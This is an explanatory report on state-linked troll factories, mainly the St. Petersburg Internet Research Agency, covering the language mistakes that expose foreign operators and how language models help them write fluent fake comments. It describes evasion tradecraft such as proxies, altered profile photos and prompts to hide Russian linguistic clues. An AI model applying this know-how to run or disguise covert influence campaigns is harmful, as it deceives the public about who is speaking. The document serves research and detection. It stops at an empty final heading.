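# Troll factories, the language mistakes that expose them, and what language models change

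## What a paid comment operation is and why its language matters

In early 2024, a small group of people from Russia used OpenAI's language models to write political comments for the messaging service Telegram, some of them posing as invented Americans on the left and the right. The English comments often argued that the United States should not support Ukraine, and very few got a like or a reply. OpenAI banned the network and named its report on it *Bad Grammar* (2024), after the ungrammatical English that the operators kept posting.

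Bad Grammar was a small influence operation, which is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The deception is about who is speaking. A comment about rising prices may be true, and many real people may agree with it, but it is part of an influence operation if an employee in another country posts it as an invented pensioner from Ohio. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) reserves "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of false information and defines influence operations by their reliance on covert activity. Similarly, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, commits in its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) to removing networks of fake accounts for their behaviour, whatever they post and whoever runs them.

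"Sway opinion" needs a broad reading, because some sponsors care more about the topic of conversation than about anyone's beliefs. Darren Linvill of Clemson University described one such campaign, which researchers call Storm-1516, in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. His team followed 11 Russian inventions about the luxury purchases of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, by counting posts on X that paired his name with a telltale word such as "Cartier". In the week after each story appeared, it made up about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on average. (That is a measure of attention. How many people believed in the Cartier jewellery is another matter.)

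A troll factory is an organisation that pays staff to post political comments under false identities. The best known is the Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg. A later one in the same city, Cyber Front Z, hired dozens of people "off the street" after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to CBS News' *Meta takes down Russian troll farm*. The Hill's *Meta took down Russian troll farm that supported country's invasion of Ukraine* reports that they worked in shifts, seven days a week, and left pro-Russian comments under posts by people such as Angelina Jolie and the Finnish prime minister. Meta (2022) judged the effort unsuccessful.

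In this report, "sponsor" means the state body or client that pays for an operation, and "operator" means a person who runs the fake accounts, whether or not that person writes the text.

This report covers comments and short posts from operations with links to a state. It excludes deepfakes (forged video or audio) and hacking, which often serve the same sponsors but leave other kinds of evidence that have little to do with grammar.

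### From sponsor to reader

Usually, a sponsor sets the themes and a contractor hires writers, who fill a quota under false names. Platforms and readers then see the text, and eventually someone becomes suspicious.

A case from Manila has most of these links. In November 2021, as Chinese ships fired water cannon at Philippine vessels, the Chinese ambassador asked Filipinos on Facebook to share their favourite things about China. Three of the hundreds of gushing replies came from a fake account in the name of "Vince Dimaano", supposedly a young man. The embassy had paid for the account, according to internal documents of a local marketing agency, InfinitUs Marketing Solutions, cited in Interaksyon's *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines*. At a Senate hearing in 2025, the majority leader, Francis Tolentino, produced what he said was an August 2023 service agreement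 between the embassy and the agency. The document provided for "keyboard warriors", according to Asia News Network's *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded 'troll farm'* (2025). The embassy and InfinitUs strongly denied the accusations, and Beijing says it does not interfere in other countries' affairs.

If the documents are right, a foreign sponsor used a local contractor. A Manila agency can hire Filipinos to write as Filipino personas, so the comments may contain none of the language mistakes a foreigner would make.

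Other operations have a language barrier between the people who give the orders and those who carry them out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader from Russia whom the Argentinian authorities had arrested. The campaign had no evident state sponsor, but outsiders rarely see instructions as clear as these. A ChatGPT user in Pakistan had received orders for each fake account to post 20 times a day, with daily progress reports. A Russian-speaking user had a second set of instructions translated into English, apparently for a colleague of the first user. The end product was in Argentinian Spanish.

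Some operations have shorter chains. The Russian state-backed operation Doppelgänger runs through two contractors, the Social Design Agency and Structura, according to Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), while a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described an in-house service with 300 operators in one province and similar teams in others. Russian operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

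Anyone looking for a state's paid writers has to separate their comments from other fake activity and from what the genuine public writes. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments left over twelve months on the Facebook and Instagram accounts of nine European news outlets. It found coordinated fake activity that included commercial spam and automated hate speech as well as political campaigns. Iran was the most affected topic.

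### Why a false local is exposed

A writer who poses as a local needs readers to believe the comments come from a neighbour or fellow voter who grew up with the same schools and television. Any sentence could contain a mistake that makes them doubt it, and a writer who posts 20 comments a day has many chances to make one. Clumsy English only makes an embassy spokesman seem less polished, because readers already know where he works.

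"American Observer", a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy" in its profile. Readers would have put this down to bad editing if an openly Russian outlet had printed it, but it undermines the channel's pretence of being American. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which reports the example, also has good evidence that operators worry about such mistakes. People working on the same campaign told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

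Chinese operators seem to have worried about their language too. In October 2025, a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi spread a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". By November, accounts posting the same memes were using a hashtag that expressed the same idea in more idiomatic Japanese. OpenAI interpreted the second hashtag as an update by the same people.

Paid commenters can reveal themselves through cultural mistakes even when their grammar is flawless. In *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues write of propagandists who lack "linguistic or cultural knowledge of their target". The risk of exposure also depends on who the commenters claim to be and where they comment. A missing article is much less likely to expose someone who poses as an immigrant, or who comments in an international forum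 where half the users write English as a second language.

### What a language model does with a comment

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the answer so far, and adds one of the likely ones. If asked for a comment by a worried Texan, it produces words that are probable in such a comment. If asked to translate a text, it produces wording that is probable in the new language for the same meaning, so word-for-word renderings become rarer. If asked to polish a draft, it tends to replace odd constructions with common ones. The operator does not need to know the target language, but an operator who doesn't know it may be unable to judge the result.

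A language model can write a whole discussion from one request. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that a Chinese operation, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", generated short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, and in many cases both a post and the replies to it. The model supplies only the text. Operators typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

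### Detection, attribution and proof

Investigators often establish that an operation exists (detection) without establishing who is behind it (attribution). OpenAI caught an Iranian campaign that had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented authors. It thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but NPR reports that OpenAI could not identify the firm. Meta both detected and attributed Cyber Front Z, linking the network to people who had been associated with the Internet Research Agency, as CBS News reported. Meta shut down 45 Facebook and 1,037 Instagram accounts, and the British government linked the group to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the agency's founder, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

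The certainty needed depends on the intended response. A platform with a policy like Meta's can delete a network of fake accounts without knowing who paid for it. A government needs stronger evidence to expel diplomats. In the Philippine case, Raissa Robles reported that analysts thought the allegations could lead to expulsions of embassy staff, but only if they proved true.

A language signal is any feature of the writing that raises or lowers suspicion that a foreign operation produced it. It can start an investigation but is rarely enough to complete one. The campaign behind "American Observer" also promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose website had an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, after the party colours, and "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian. An English or German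 writer would be unlikely to use that word, so OpenAI inferred that the article had been machine-translated from a Slavic language. The word does not identify that language as Russian, because several Slavic languages have it, and it does not show that anyone paid for the article. The link to Russia came from the ChatGPT accounts, which very likely originated there and whose operators wrote their prompts in Russian. Even with that evidence, OpenAI could not determine how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

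Some mistakes are better evidence of copying than of nationality. Nimmo notes that in early 2020 an Iranian operation wrote "U.S. navay" for "U.S. Navy", and researchers could trace the misspelling to each place where someone had pasted the text unedited. Anyone could make that typo, but it was so rare that two unconnected writers were unlikely to share it.

Much public suspicion rests on far less evidence. In 2026 viral posts claimed that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced Russian bots. Posts also linked the story to the German party AfD, the American MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity.

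### The Breakout Scale

Researchers can find an operation without knowing how much it mattered. Outsiders seldom know what the sponsor wanted, and they cannot poll the audience before and after. Nimmo therefore proposed measuring how far an operation's messages spread, which researchers can observe, because a message has to reach people before it can change their minds. He used the term "breakout" for a message moving from the community where the operation planted it into a new one, and sorted operations into six categories by how far they had got.

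| Category | What it takes | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017: 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, back to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon: hundreds of accounts on three platforms, with reactions only from each other |
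| Three | Breakouts on several platforms, but no mainstream coverage | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press picked it up |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the material | The *Los Angeles Times* embedding Internet Research Agency tweets in a 2017 article |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
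| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's 2016 hack and leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior party staff resigned |

A rating describes an operation's potential rather than actual impact at one moment, and it can rise and later fall. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring firearms, which alone puts the operation in Category Six. But fewer than a dozen people turned up on one side and about 60 on the other, and nobody was hurt.

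The same caution applies to the operations above. OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category One and the Burke Institute campaign at the low end of Category Three. It put the Rudnev campaign at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina had run some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions.

A higher category does not imply better writing. In a Russian operation at the top of Category Three, OpenAI traced six tweets to a single prompt. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

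*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* objects that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits badly where wide exposure is unnecessary. A fake persona who spends months befriending the members of one local group might never leave Category One, however much those members came to trust it. Placing an operation in any of the six categories also doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

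## What reporters found inside the St. Petersburg troll factory

Most of what the public knows about daily work at the Internet Research Agency comes from Russian reporters who got inside it and from staff who later talked to the press. None of them saw the whole organisation. Departments stayed separate, and the employees whom the American journalist Adrian Chen interviewed did not know their chief executive's name. Each account is good evidence about the work its source saw over a few months. Figures for the whole agency, such as total staff and budgets, mostly come from leaks and later investigations.

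### How the evidence came out

In August 2013, an advert on Russian social networks offered jobs for "internet operators" in a "chic office" in Olgino, a neighbourhood of St. Petersburg, with weekly pay and free food. Hettena's *The Origins of the Internet Research Agency* reprints the text in English. Natalya Lvova answered a similar advert and described her visit on the social network VK. Each team member wrote around 100 comments a day. A coordinator told her that the team had supported one candidate for mayor of Moscow the day before and was now slandering his rival, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

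Alexandra Garmazhapova of *Novaya Gazeta* and Andrei Soshnikov of the local paper *Moy Rayon* followed her in by applying for jobs. The agency photocopied applicants' passports but did not check who they were, according to *How They Did It*, Ben Nimmo and Aric Toler's history of the exposés for GIJN. Garmazhapova saw separate offices for bloggers, commentators and a "rapid reaction department". A manager told her that the agency used people because search engines sometimes banned software that posted comments. *Novaya Gazeta* also found out that Yevgeny Prigozhin was behind the business, because its reporters recognised a woman in the office. She worked for his catering company, Concord, and had once taken a job at their newspaper to spy on it.

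An applicant sees the office briefly and hears what managers tell newcomers. That was enough to establish the task, the quota and the link to Prigozhin within weeks of the agency's registration on 26 July 2013, but it revealed little about how employees worked once they had settled in.

In 2014 a hacker group, Anonymous International, published hundreds of stolen emails that it said came from agency staff. BuzzFeed News' *New Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Targeting Obama, Harry Potter Fans* used the leak to describe a covert campaign in the comment sections of American websites. Hackers can forge or edit what they publish, and Chen looked into the leak for a 2015 *New York Times Magazine* article, which appears in full on StopFake. Mikhail Burchik, whom the documents listed as executive director, told Chen that he had never worked at the agency, but Chen found that the email address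 in the leak matched the one on Burchik's own website. He also used the leak to trace Katarina Aistova, a former hotel receptionist, who confirmed that she had left comments on American news sites for the agency.

Lyudmila Savchuk, a journalist and environmental activist, supplied the richest material. She took a job at the agency in early 2015 to investigate it, copied dozens of documents to her private email, secretly filmed the office and gave everything to Soshnikov. In his article, Soshnikov identified his source only as "Alexei", and Savchuk came forward about two months later. Because the documents and the story both came from her, Soshnikov's leak and Savchuk's interviews amount to a single source.

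Outsiders could check the documents against public posts. Global Voices compared a brief with a blog post by "Natalya Drozdova", one of the fake accounts on the leaked list. Both were dated 28 February 2015, the day after the opposition politician Boris Nemtsov was murdered. Staff were to suggest that Ukrainian figures might be involved and to call the murder a provocation meant to bring people onto the streets. "Natalya" wrote that Nemtsov's own side had sacrificed him, pointed out that his companion was a model from Kyiv, and called the murder a provocation to start a revolution. The post is close enough to the brief, though not word for word, to suggest that someone was working from it. Separately, Soshnikov used a service that maps where social media users post from to trace an Instagram account full of pro-Kremlin graphics to 55 Savushkina Street, the agency's office since 2014.

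Marat Burkhard, a St. Petersburg blogger, spent two months on a desk that commented in the online forums of Russian towns. He described the work in *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, published by the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The article includes two assignments and the comments written for them. In 2018 Marat Mindiyarov gave *The Washington Post* a similar account, summarised in *‘White is Black and Black is White.’* (Morris, 2018). The two men share a first name and worked at the factory in the same winter. Both described staged debates between three colleagues, and both tried and failed to get an English-language job. They may be one person using two surnames, so it is safer not to treat the accounts as independent.

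Vitaly Bespalov, an unemployed journalism graduate, went to an interview at the troll factory without knowing what it did, and stayed because he thought he could publish a story about it. He later did so anonymously. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, says he started in September 2014 and rewrote 20 articles a day for fake Ukrainian news sites. TIME says he started in autumn 2015 and posted comments from fake accounts. Both say he left around New Year, so one of them probably has the year wrong. He remembers the factory starting to advertise for English speakers as he left, and a former employee dated such an advert to March 2015, which fits better with the earlier date.

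That former employee was talking to RBC, a Russian business news outlet, which published an investigation by Polina Rusyayeva and Andrei Zakharov on 17 October 2017. It reported the American operation's cost, staff size and accounts, which individual writers could not know. The reporters drew on former staff, a source close to the agency's leaders, an internal Telegram chat and a leaked list of accounts. The account list is the firmest part, because the platforms had already suspended those accounts. The cost figures depend on unnamed sources and RBC's calculations. Four months later, American prosecutors indicted 13 Russians and said more than 80 people were working on the agency's American project in July 2016, close to RBC's number. Several former workers thought the charges were well founded, according to MPR News' *Ex-workers at Russian 'troll factory' trust US indictment* (2018).

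### From nine to nine

Together, the accounts give a fairly clear picture of a shift on the Russian-language desks in the winter of 2014–15.

Applicants had to write test texts to get the job. Burkhard wrote first about the pros and cons of vegetarianism and then about Russia's humanitarian convoys to Donetsk, in eastern Ukraine. *Revealed* (Davies, 2017) translates an anonymous interview with another recruit, whose test was a comment on "fascist elements in the United States". Managers also asked about politics, but not very effectively. Burkhard hid his pro-Western views because he was sure he wouldn't be hired otherwise. Bespalov submitted sympathetic articles about the opposition, gay rights and the protest group Pussy Riot, and the interviewer hired him because he could write.

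The day shift began at nine in the morning and lasted 12 hours, and employees typically worked two days on and two days off. They first switched on a proxy service, which hid that they were posting from St. Petersburg. Then they opened the day's "technical tasks", which listed the topics, the opinions to express and the conclusion to reach. The instructions that Savchuk leaked required keywords in both headline and text, a picture or video, and at least 700 characters for a blog post (1,000 at night). A post that missed any requirement did not count towards the quota.

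Savchuk was in a small team, Special Projects, that created false identities with lives outside politics. One of hers was a fortune-teller called Cantadora, who gave advice on relationships and weight loss and occasionally said the spirits had told her Russia would prevail. Ordinary commenters used simpler accounts. "Sergei K.", who joined in 2018, said in RFE/RL's *Inside The 'Propaganda Kitchen'* that he had probably worked with more than 100 of them. He and his colleagues registered accounts with a huge stack of SIM cards and stole profile photos, which they flipped or turned black-and-white to defeat image searches. They also tried to match the persona to the subject, because a teenage girl commenting on a nuclear arms treaty would look odd.

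People on Burkhard's desk worked in teams of three. One played the villain, who criticised the authorities, the second answered with a picture, and the third added a link to supporting material. When President Vladimir Putin attended a village church near Voronezh for Orthodox Christmas, the villain dismissed the visit as a bid for popularity, and the other two scolded him for it. The trio repeated the exchange on 35 town forums, in alphabetical order. Few real people joined in. But RFE/RL reported that another of the trio's topics, supposed NATO troops in Ukraine, rose to the top of the search engine Yandex, which helps to explain why the instructions emphasised keywords so heavily. The trolls had to use each keyword in exactly the form given. Russian nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so this rule could force a native speaker to write bad Russian.

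Burkhard had to write 135 comments of at least 200 characters each during a 12-hour shift. That meant one every five minutes and 20 seconds without a break, which left little time to read. In *My life as a troll*, an account for the Danish Institute for International Studies, Savchuk said that commenters almost never read the articles they commented on. They followed the link, scrolled to the bottom and typed or pasted in the opinion assigned for that day.

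Managers checked the work, and fines were common. Being a minute late cost 500 roubles, roughly a sixth of a day's pay at Burkhard's rate. Hettena also reports fines for missing the quota and for copying and pasting. In 2013, though, a fellow applicant had told Soshnikov that nobody upstairs read his posts, so he copied Wikipedia. An ideology test of 15 or 20 questions included one about who the American spokeswoman Jen Psaki was. Burkhard got into trouble for posting a cartoon of Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's pro-Russian former president, when he had meant to mock the current one. Good work and full quotas could earn bonuses.

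| Witness | Work | Quota | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in 2013 (GIJN, Hettena) | Comments on Russian politics | About 100 comments a day | 25,960 roubles |
| Burkhard (RFE/RL) | Town forums | 135 comments per 12-hour shift | 45,000 roubles |
| Savchuk (StopFake) | Character blogs | 15 posts and 150–200 comments over two 12-hour shifts | 41,000 roubles |
| Bespalov (GBH, TIME) | Fake Ukrainian news, by GBH's account | 20 rewritten articles a day | 45,000 roubles |
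| Anonymous ex-employee (Davies) | Would not say | About 200 comments and 20 news posts a day | 80,000–90,000 roubles with bonuses |
| Sergei K., from 2018 (RFE/RL) | Comments under news outlets' posts | Up to 120 comments per 11-hour shift | 45,000 roubles |

The witnesses disagree on details. Techdirt's *Putin Has Shifted His Internet Propaganda Army Into Overdrive*, quoting the Associated Press, gives Savchuk's quota as 160 blog posts in a single shift. The anonymous ex-employee worked eight hours a day instead of 12. Some of these differences must reflect different desks and years, and some may come from reporters using "post" and "comment" interchangeably. The most consistent figure is the pay, about 45,000 roubles a month (about $700 at the time). Bespalov said this was double the going rate for the work he was looking for, and Chen compared Savchuk's slightly lower wage to that of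 a tenured professor.

Estimates of the total staff range from about 250 to 900. Mindiyarov estimated that 300 to 400 people worked in his building, and Soshnikov used the leaked documents to estimate over 400. Burkhard remembered about 40 rooms with about 20 people in each, which would make 800. Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017) reports that RBC's investigation found 800 to 900 staff in mid-2015, but Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory’s U.S. operations* gives a total of about 250 from the same investigation. The two totals may refer to different years. People who worked shifts in one room also couldn't easily count the staff in the others.

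### Debts, easy money and embarrassment

Most of the writers who talked said they joined for the money. The man in Davies's translation had graduated in philosophy in 2014 with large debts and read about the agency in an article presumably meant as an exposé. The test comment made him "a little ashamed, but it was funny too". He stayed for the pay, bought a Mazda, and came to think that nobody believed the posts, not even the people who wrote them. Alan Baskayev, who worked on the foreign desk, told the independent channel Dozhd that he needed the money "like everyone" and that conscience played no part. In The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Troll Describes Night Shift as 'Bacchanalia'*, he remembers the place as a joke for cheerful 20-year-olds. Sergei K. also found it funny at first, and his team openly mocked Putin, although their job was to praise him. After about a year he had migraines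 and a bad conscience.

Many left quickly. Aistova stayed a month and a half, Burkhard two months, Savchuk two or two and a half depending on the account, Bespalov three and a half, and Baskayev about five. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Tells All About Influencing U.S. Elections* (2017) reports that "Maxim", another former member of the foreign desk, told Dozhd he had stayed for 18 months, until early 2015.

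The employees who talked to reporters are a poor sample of the workforce. Savchuk took a job at the agency to expose it, and Bespalov stayed for the same reason. Sergei K. contacted RFE/RL, one of his old targets, partly to make amends. A happy employee who believed in the work would have little reason to call an opposition television channel, and anyone who does call one has a reason to play down how much they believed at the time. Their short stays are also a poor guide to how long employees usually lasted, because people who leave after two months are more available for interviews than people who never leave.

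Aistova is an exception because she didn't volunteer to talk. Chen found her through the hacked emails, and she told him that she loved Russia and that Western media were unfair to Putin. She also brought a notorious neo-Nazi to the interview and introduced him as her brother. Soon afterwards, a news site based in the agency's old building published photos of the meeting to smear Chen. It is hard to know how much of what she told him she believed, so her interview is only weak evidence that sincere believers were more common than the volunteers' accounts imply.

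The witnesses' accounts of their colleagues are more useful than their accounts of themselves. Burkhard thought most were politically ignorant young people who would write whatever they were told. But he also heard people in the cafeteria still arguing furiously for the opinions they had been typing all day, and called them fanatics. Bespalov knew people who had been there for three years "and never thought once what it was all about". He too remembered a minority of enthusiasts, who called themselves "Putin's trolls". These are impressions from people who disliked the place, but the leaked rules, which did not count posts under 700 characters, also suggest that the employer did not expect its writers to care about the quality of their posts.

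The claim that staff were loosely committed holds up reasonably well for the Russian-language desks in 2014 and 2015, although nobody can put a percentage on it. It may be less true of later years. Davies's ex-employee said that management fired him while cutting staff after the bad publicity, and had begun to recruit people who believed what they wrote, partly to keep out moles. That policy can't have fully succeeded, given what Sergei K. saw in 2018.

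### The American desk

The Moscow Times, covering the RBC investigation, reports that the March 2015 job advert asked for fluent English and creative writing skills. The agency tested applicants for both. Mindiyarov, who spoke English, tried to transfer to the department that targeted Americans on Facebook but failed, because "you had to know English perfectly". Burkhard blamed his own rejection on having told the interviewers that he had no political opinions. "Maxim" remembered colleagues from St. Petersburg University who had studied languages, journalism or international relations.

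He also described a different standard for the foreign desk, where quality mattered more than the number of posts, at least at first. His interview with Dozhd, which MEMRI's *Former Employee Of Saint Petersburg 'Troll Factory'* (2017) translates, suggests that the foreign desk looked down on the Russian one as "bots and trolls". Staff read the comments under *New York Times* and *Washington Post* articles to see what Americans were arguing about, then joined in to make the argument worse. Managers measured success by reactions such as likes. They also told the writers not to mention Russia or Putin, because Americans did not talk about them.

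The two desks differed, for example, in how they treated Barack Obama. Burkhard once had to write 135 comments about Obama chewing gum in India, and the assignment included the required conclusion, a racist insult. On the foreign desk, according to "Maxim", calling Obama an ape could get you fined.

RBC's figures suggest a small, fairly cheap operation. The American department tripled in about a year to between 80 and 90 people. It spent about $2.3 million over two years, mostly on staff in Russia, according to Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017). About $120,000 went on social media promotion and $80,000 on supporting some 100 American activists, who did not suspect where the money came from. These figures are roughly consistent. RBC put salaries at about $1 million a year, so salaries, promotion and support for activists account for all but about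 $100,000 of the two-year total. For 90 people, that is about $930 a month each in salary, close to the 55,000 roubles ($960) that Mother Jones gives for the most junior staff.

In September 2016 the American department posted more than 1,000 pieces of content a week, or about 11 or 12 per employee. Burkhard's quota, at three or four shifts a week, came to well over 400 comments a week. The American department therefore had far more time for each piece, though the comparison is rough because a post on a Facebook page takes longer than a forum comment and not everyone in the department was a writer.

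It is unclear whether foreign-language work paid much better. Burkhard had heard that staff with foreign languages earned 65,000 roubles or more. Baskayev, who was one of them, got 50,000, and the 2015 advert offered 40,000 to 50,000. For junior writers on the American desk, summaries of RBC's report give 55,000, 60,000 or as much as 80,000 roubles. At least one summary also mentions bonuses for audience reactions. A premium of a fifth to a third over the Russian desks seems likely, though some of that may reflect a general rise in wages between 2015 and 2017.

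The agency also tried to train its writers. On the Russian side, managers held grammar classes because posts were full of mistakes, and one trainer would print out the most illiterate ones, pass them around and sigh. On the foreign side, staff had to watch the American political drama *House of Cards* in English. In lessons, they also corrected the tenses, apostrophes and commas in each other's comments. "In fact, we taught each other," said "Maxim". There was no American in the room, so they could presumably correct only the mistakes that one of them recognised.

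The trolls' English varied widely. Klishin (2014), who saw hacked emails from a Russian trolling campaign aimed at the United States, noted comments with serious grammatical errors. Aistova, asked to write as an average American woman, wrote "I live in such developed society". Baskayev had to write as a Kentucky redneck, then as a poor white taxpayer from Minnesota, and 15 minutes later in the slang of Black New Yorkers. He kept 20 accounts on one forum because moderators banned all but two of them, though he did not say whether his language gave them away.

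The troll factory's most convincing account posed as an ultra-conservative American on Twitter for a little more than 18 months. Mainstream media repeatedly quoted it, and it interacted with top officials. *From Troll Farm to Trump* (2017), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found no sign that any of the people it dealt with knew where it came from. A whistle-blower in Russia exposed it. The clumsiest examples date from 2014 and this account from 2016 and 2017, so the agency may have improved. But its desks also hired differently and rewarded different things, and a reader who had learned to recognise the troll factory from its clumsy comments would have had no reason to suspect this account.

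### A one-rouble victory

Savchuk sued the agency for employing her without a proper contract. She asked for unpaid wages, damages and the closure of the company. Her lawyer, Ivan Pavlov, hoped the case would force the agency to answer questions in public. At a hearing in June 2015 the agency's lawyer accepted the claims and offered to pay, as Pavlov recounted in Global Voices' *Russian ‘Troll Factory’ Agrees to Compensate Former Employee* (2015). In August a St. Petersburg court awarded her the one rouble in damages she had requested. UNIAN's *A Russian Internet propaganda effort on Ukraine exposed* (2015) reports that she was also awarded a month's back pay. The court did not close the company, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex-Kremlin Internet Troll Wins Suit Against Ex-Employer*.

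Savchuk said that she had proved the trolls existed. According to the BBC's *Ex-Russian 'troll' wins lawsuit against propaganda 'factory'*, a representative of the agency said that it did market research and that he knew of no trolling. The case was about employment law, so the judgment is better evidence that she worked there than of what she did there. Accounts also differ on how she left. Chen wrote that she quit on the day Soshnikov's article came out, while RFE/RL reported that the agency had fired her.

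By then the company was already changing its name. When Chen visited Savushkina Street in April 2015, a receptionist told him that Internet Research had moved out because it was giving the building a bad reputation. The Federal News Agency, a website that former employees considered part of the same operation, was still there. Meduza's sources said in 2017 that the work was continuing under other names, with about 50 people left on the American desk. In 2018, Sergei K.'s employer was called Mixinfo. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, as platforms kept deleting its fake accounts, the organisation shifted more effort to a group of supposed news outlets led by the Federal News Agency. In 2022, some of its people were behind Cyber Front Z. Prigozhin, who by then also headed the Wagner mercenary group, led a failed rebellion against Moscow in 2023 and died in a plane crash two months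 later.

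## Why the writing is careless

The Internet Research Agency gave its writers quotas because comments are easy to count. A supervisor can check in a minute whether someone has posted 135 comments, but neither the supervisor nor the sponsor can find out whether any of them changed a reader's mind without spending more than anyone would pay for forum comments.

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it cannot fully observe. In a paid comment operation, the problem arises both between the sponsor and the contractor and between the contractor and its writers. The sponsor wants to change opinions but sees only reports of posts, so it pays for posts. The contractor then sets its writers a quota. A writer who spends ten minutes finding out how Texans complain about fuel prices produces a better comment but earns nothing extra. The contractor knows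 much more than the sponsor about how the campaign is going and may lose the contract if it admits that nobody is reading, so it has a reason to report whichever numbers look impressive.

A leaked report dated May 2014 covers a $75,000 trial of the agency's campaign on American websites. According to BuzzFeed News, the commercial director listed more than 2,500 comments on 30 news sites and 1,220 tweets from 12 accounts. Those figures count posts, so they would have been the same even if no American reader had believed the comments.

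### 100 careless comments or 30 careful ones

In an example with invented numbers, a writer has ten hours of writing time in a shift. A careless comment takes six minutes. A careful one takes 20, because the writer reads the article first, looks up idioms and checks the grammar. The employer pays 3,000 roubles for a shift of 100 comments and deducts 10 roubles for each missing one. One in 100 careless comments wins over a reader, compared with one in 20 careful ones.

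| | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Time per comment | 6 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Comments per shift | 100 | 30 |
| Pay per shift | 3,000 roubles | 2,300 roubles |
| Readers won over per shift | 1 | 1.5 |

The careful writer wins over 50% more readers than the careless one for less money, so the sponsor would choose the careful writer if it could see the last row of the table. But a careful writer earns almost a quarter less per day, so anyone who is there for the money will be careless.

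The employer could try spot checks. A supervisor who reads one comment in 20 will see five of a careless writer's comments per shift. The fine for each bad one caught must then exceed 140 roubles to outweigh the 700 roubles the writer gains by being careless. If the supervisor recognises only half of the bad comments, the fine must exceed 280 roubles, and a supervisor who barely knows the language will miss most of them.

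The sponsor might also be happy with the careless writer. A writer can produce 30 careful comments or 100 careless ones in the same time, so a careful comment has to be worth more than three and a third careless ones to justify the time. In the example it is worth five. If it were worth only two, the sponsor should prefer the 100 careless ones.

### Not enough good linguists

Some writers make mistakes because they can't do any better. Cheravitch (2019) argues in *What Translation Troubles Can Tell Us About Russian Information Warfare* that the Russian military struggles to hire people with good language skills. Graduates of top universities earn more in private companies than as junior military researchers. One psychological warfare unit advertised a job that required English but paid much less than the regional average. Military intelligence recruited a programmer with "intermediate" English,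 who left after a year. The military could draw technical talent from Russia's thriving hacker underground, but it had no similar source of linguists or experts on foreign cultures.

One advert and one departing programmer are weak evidence about current recruitment. But the language mistakes are much older than social media, so comment quotas can't be their only cause. In the late 1930s, the Red Army's propaganda units often botched leaflets in Finnish and Japanese. During the Second World War, they forced prisoners of war to help because they had too few linguists.

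Review by superiors did not prevent mistakes either. Cheravitch thinks that senior officials probably approve and scrutinise Russian military operations, yet the supposed hacker "Guccifer 2.0" wrote poor Romanian during the interference in the 2016 American election. A senior officer who can't read Romanian can't catch mistakes in it. Cheravitch also suspects that weak oversight and too much faith in automation contributed. The Russian military's psychological warfare school began teaching machine translation some time after the 2008 war with Georgia.

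Poor English can come from lack of skill or lack of effort, but someone who isn't trying should also write badly in their first language. The Internet Research Agency held grammar classes for Russians writing in Russian, which suggests a lack of effort, though its keyword rules forced some of the errors. Low pay is a weaker explanation, because RFE/RL reported that the agency paid more than most journalists earned. A good wage can attract better writers, but it won't make them write carefully if they keep the job by filling a quota.

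### Cyber Front Z

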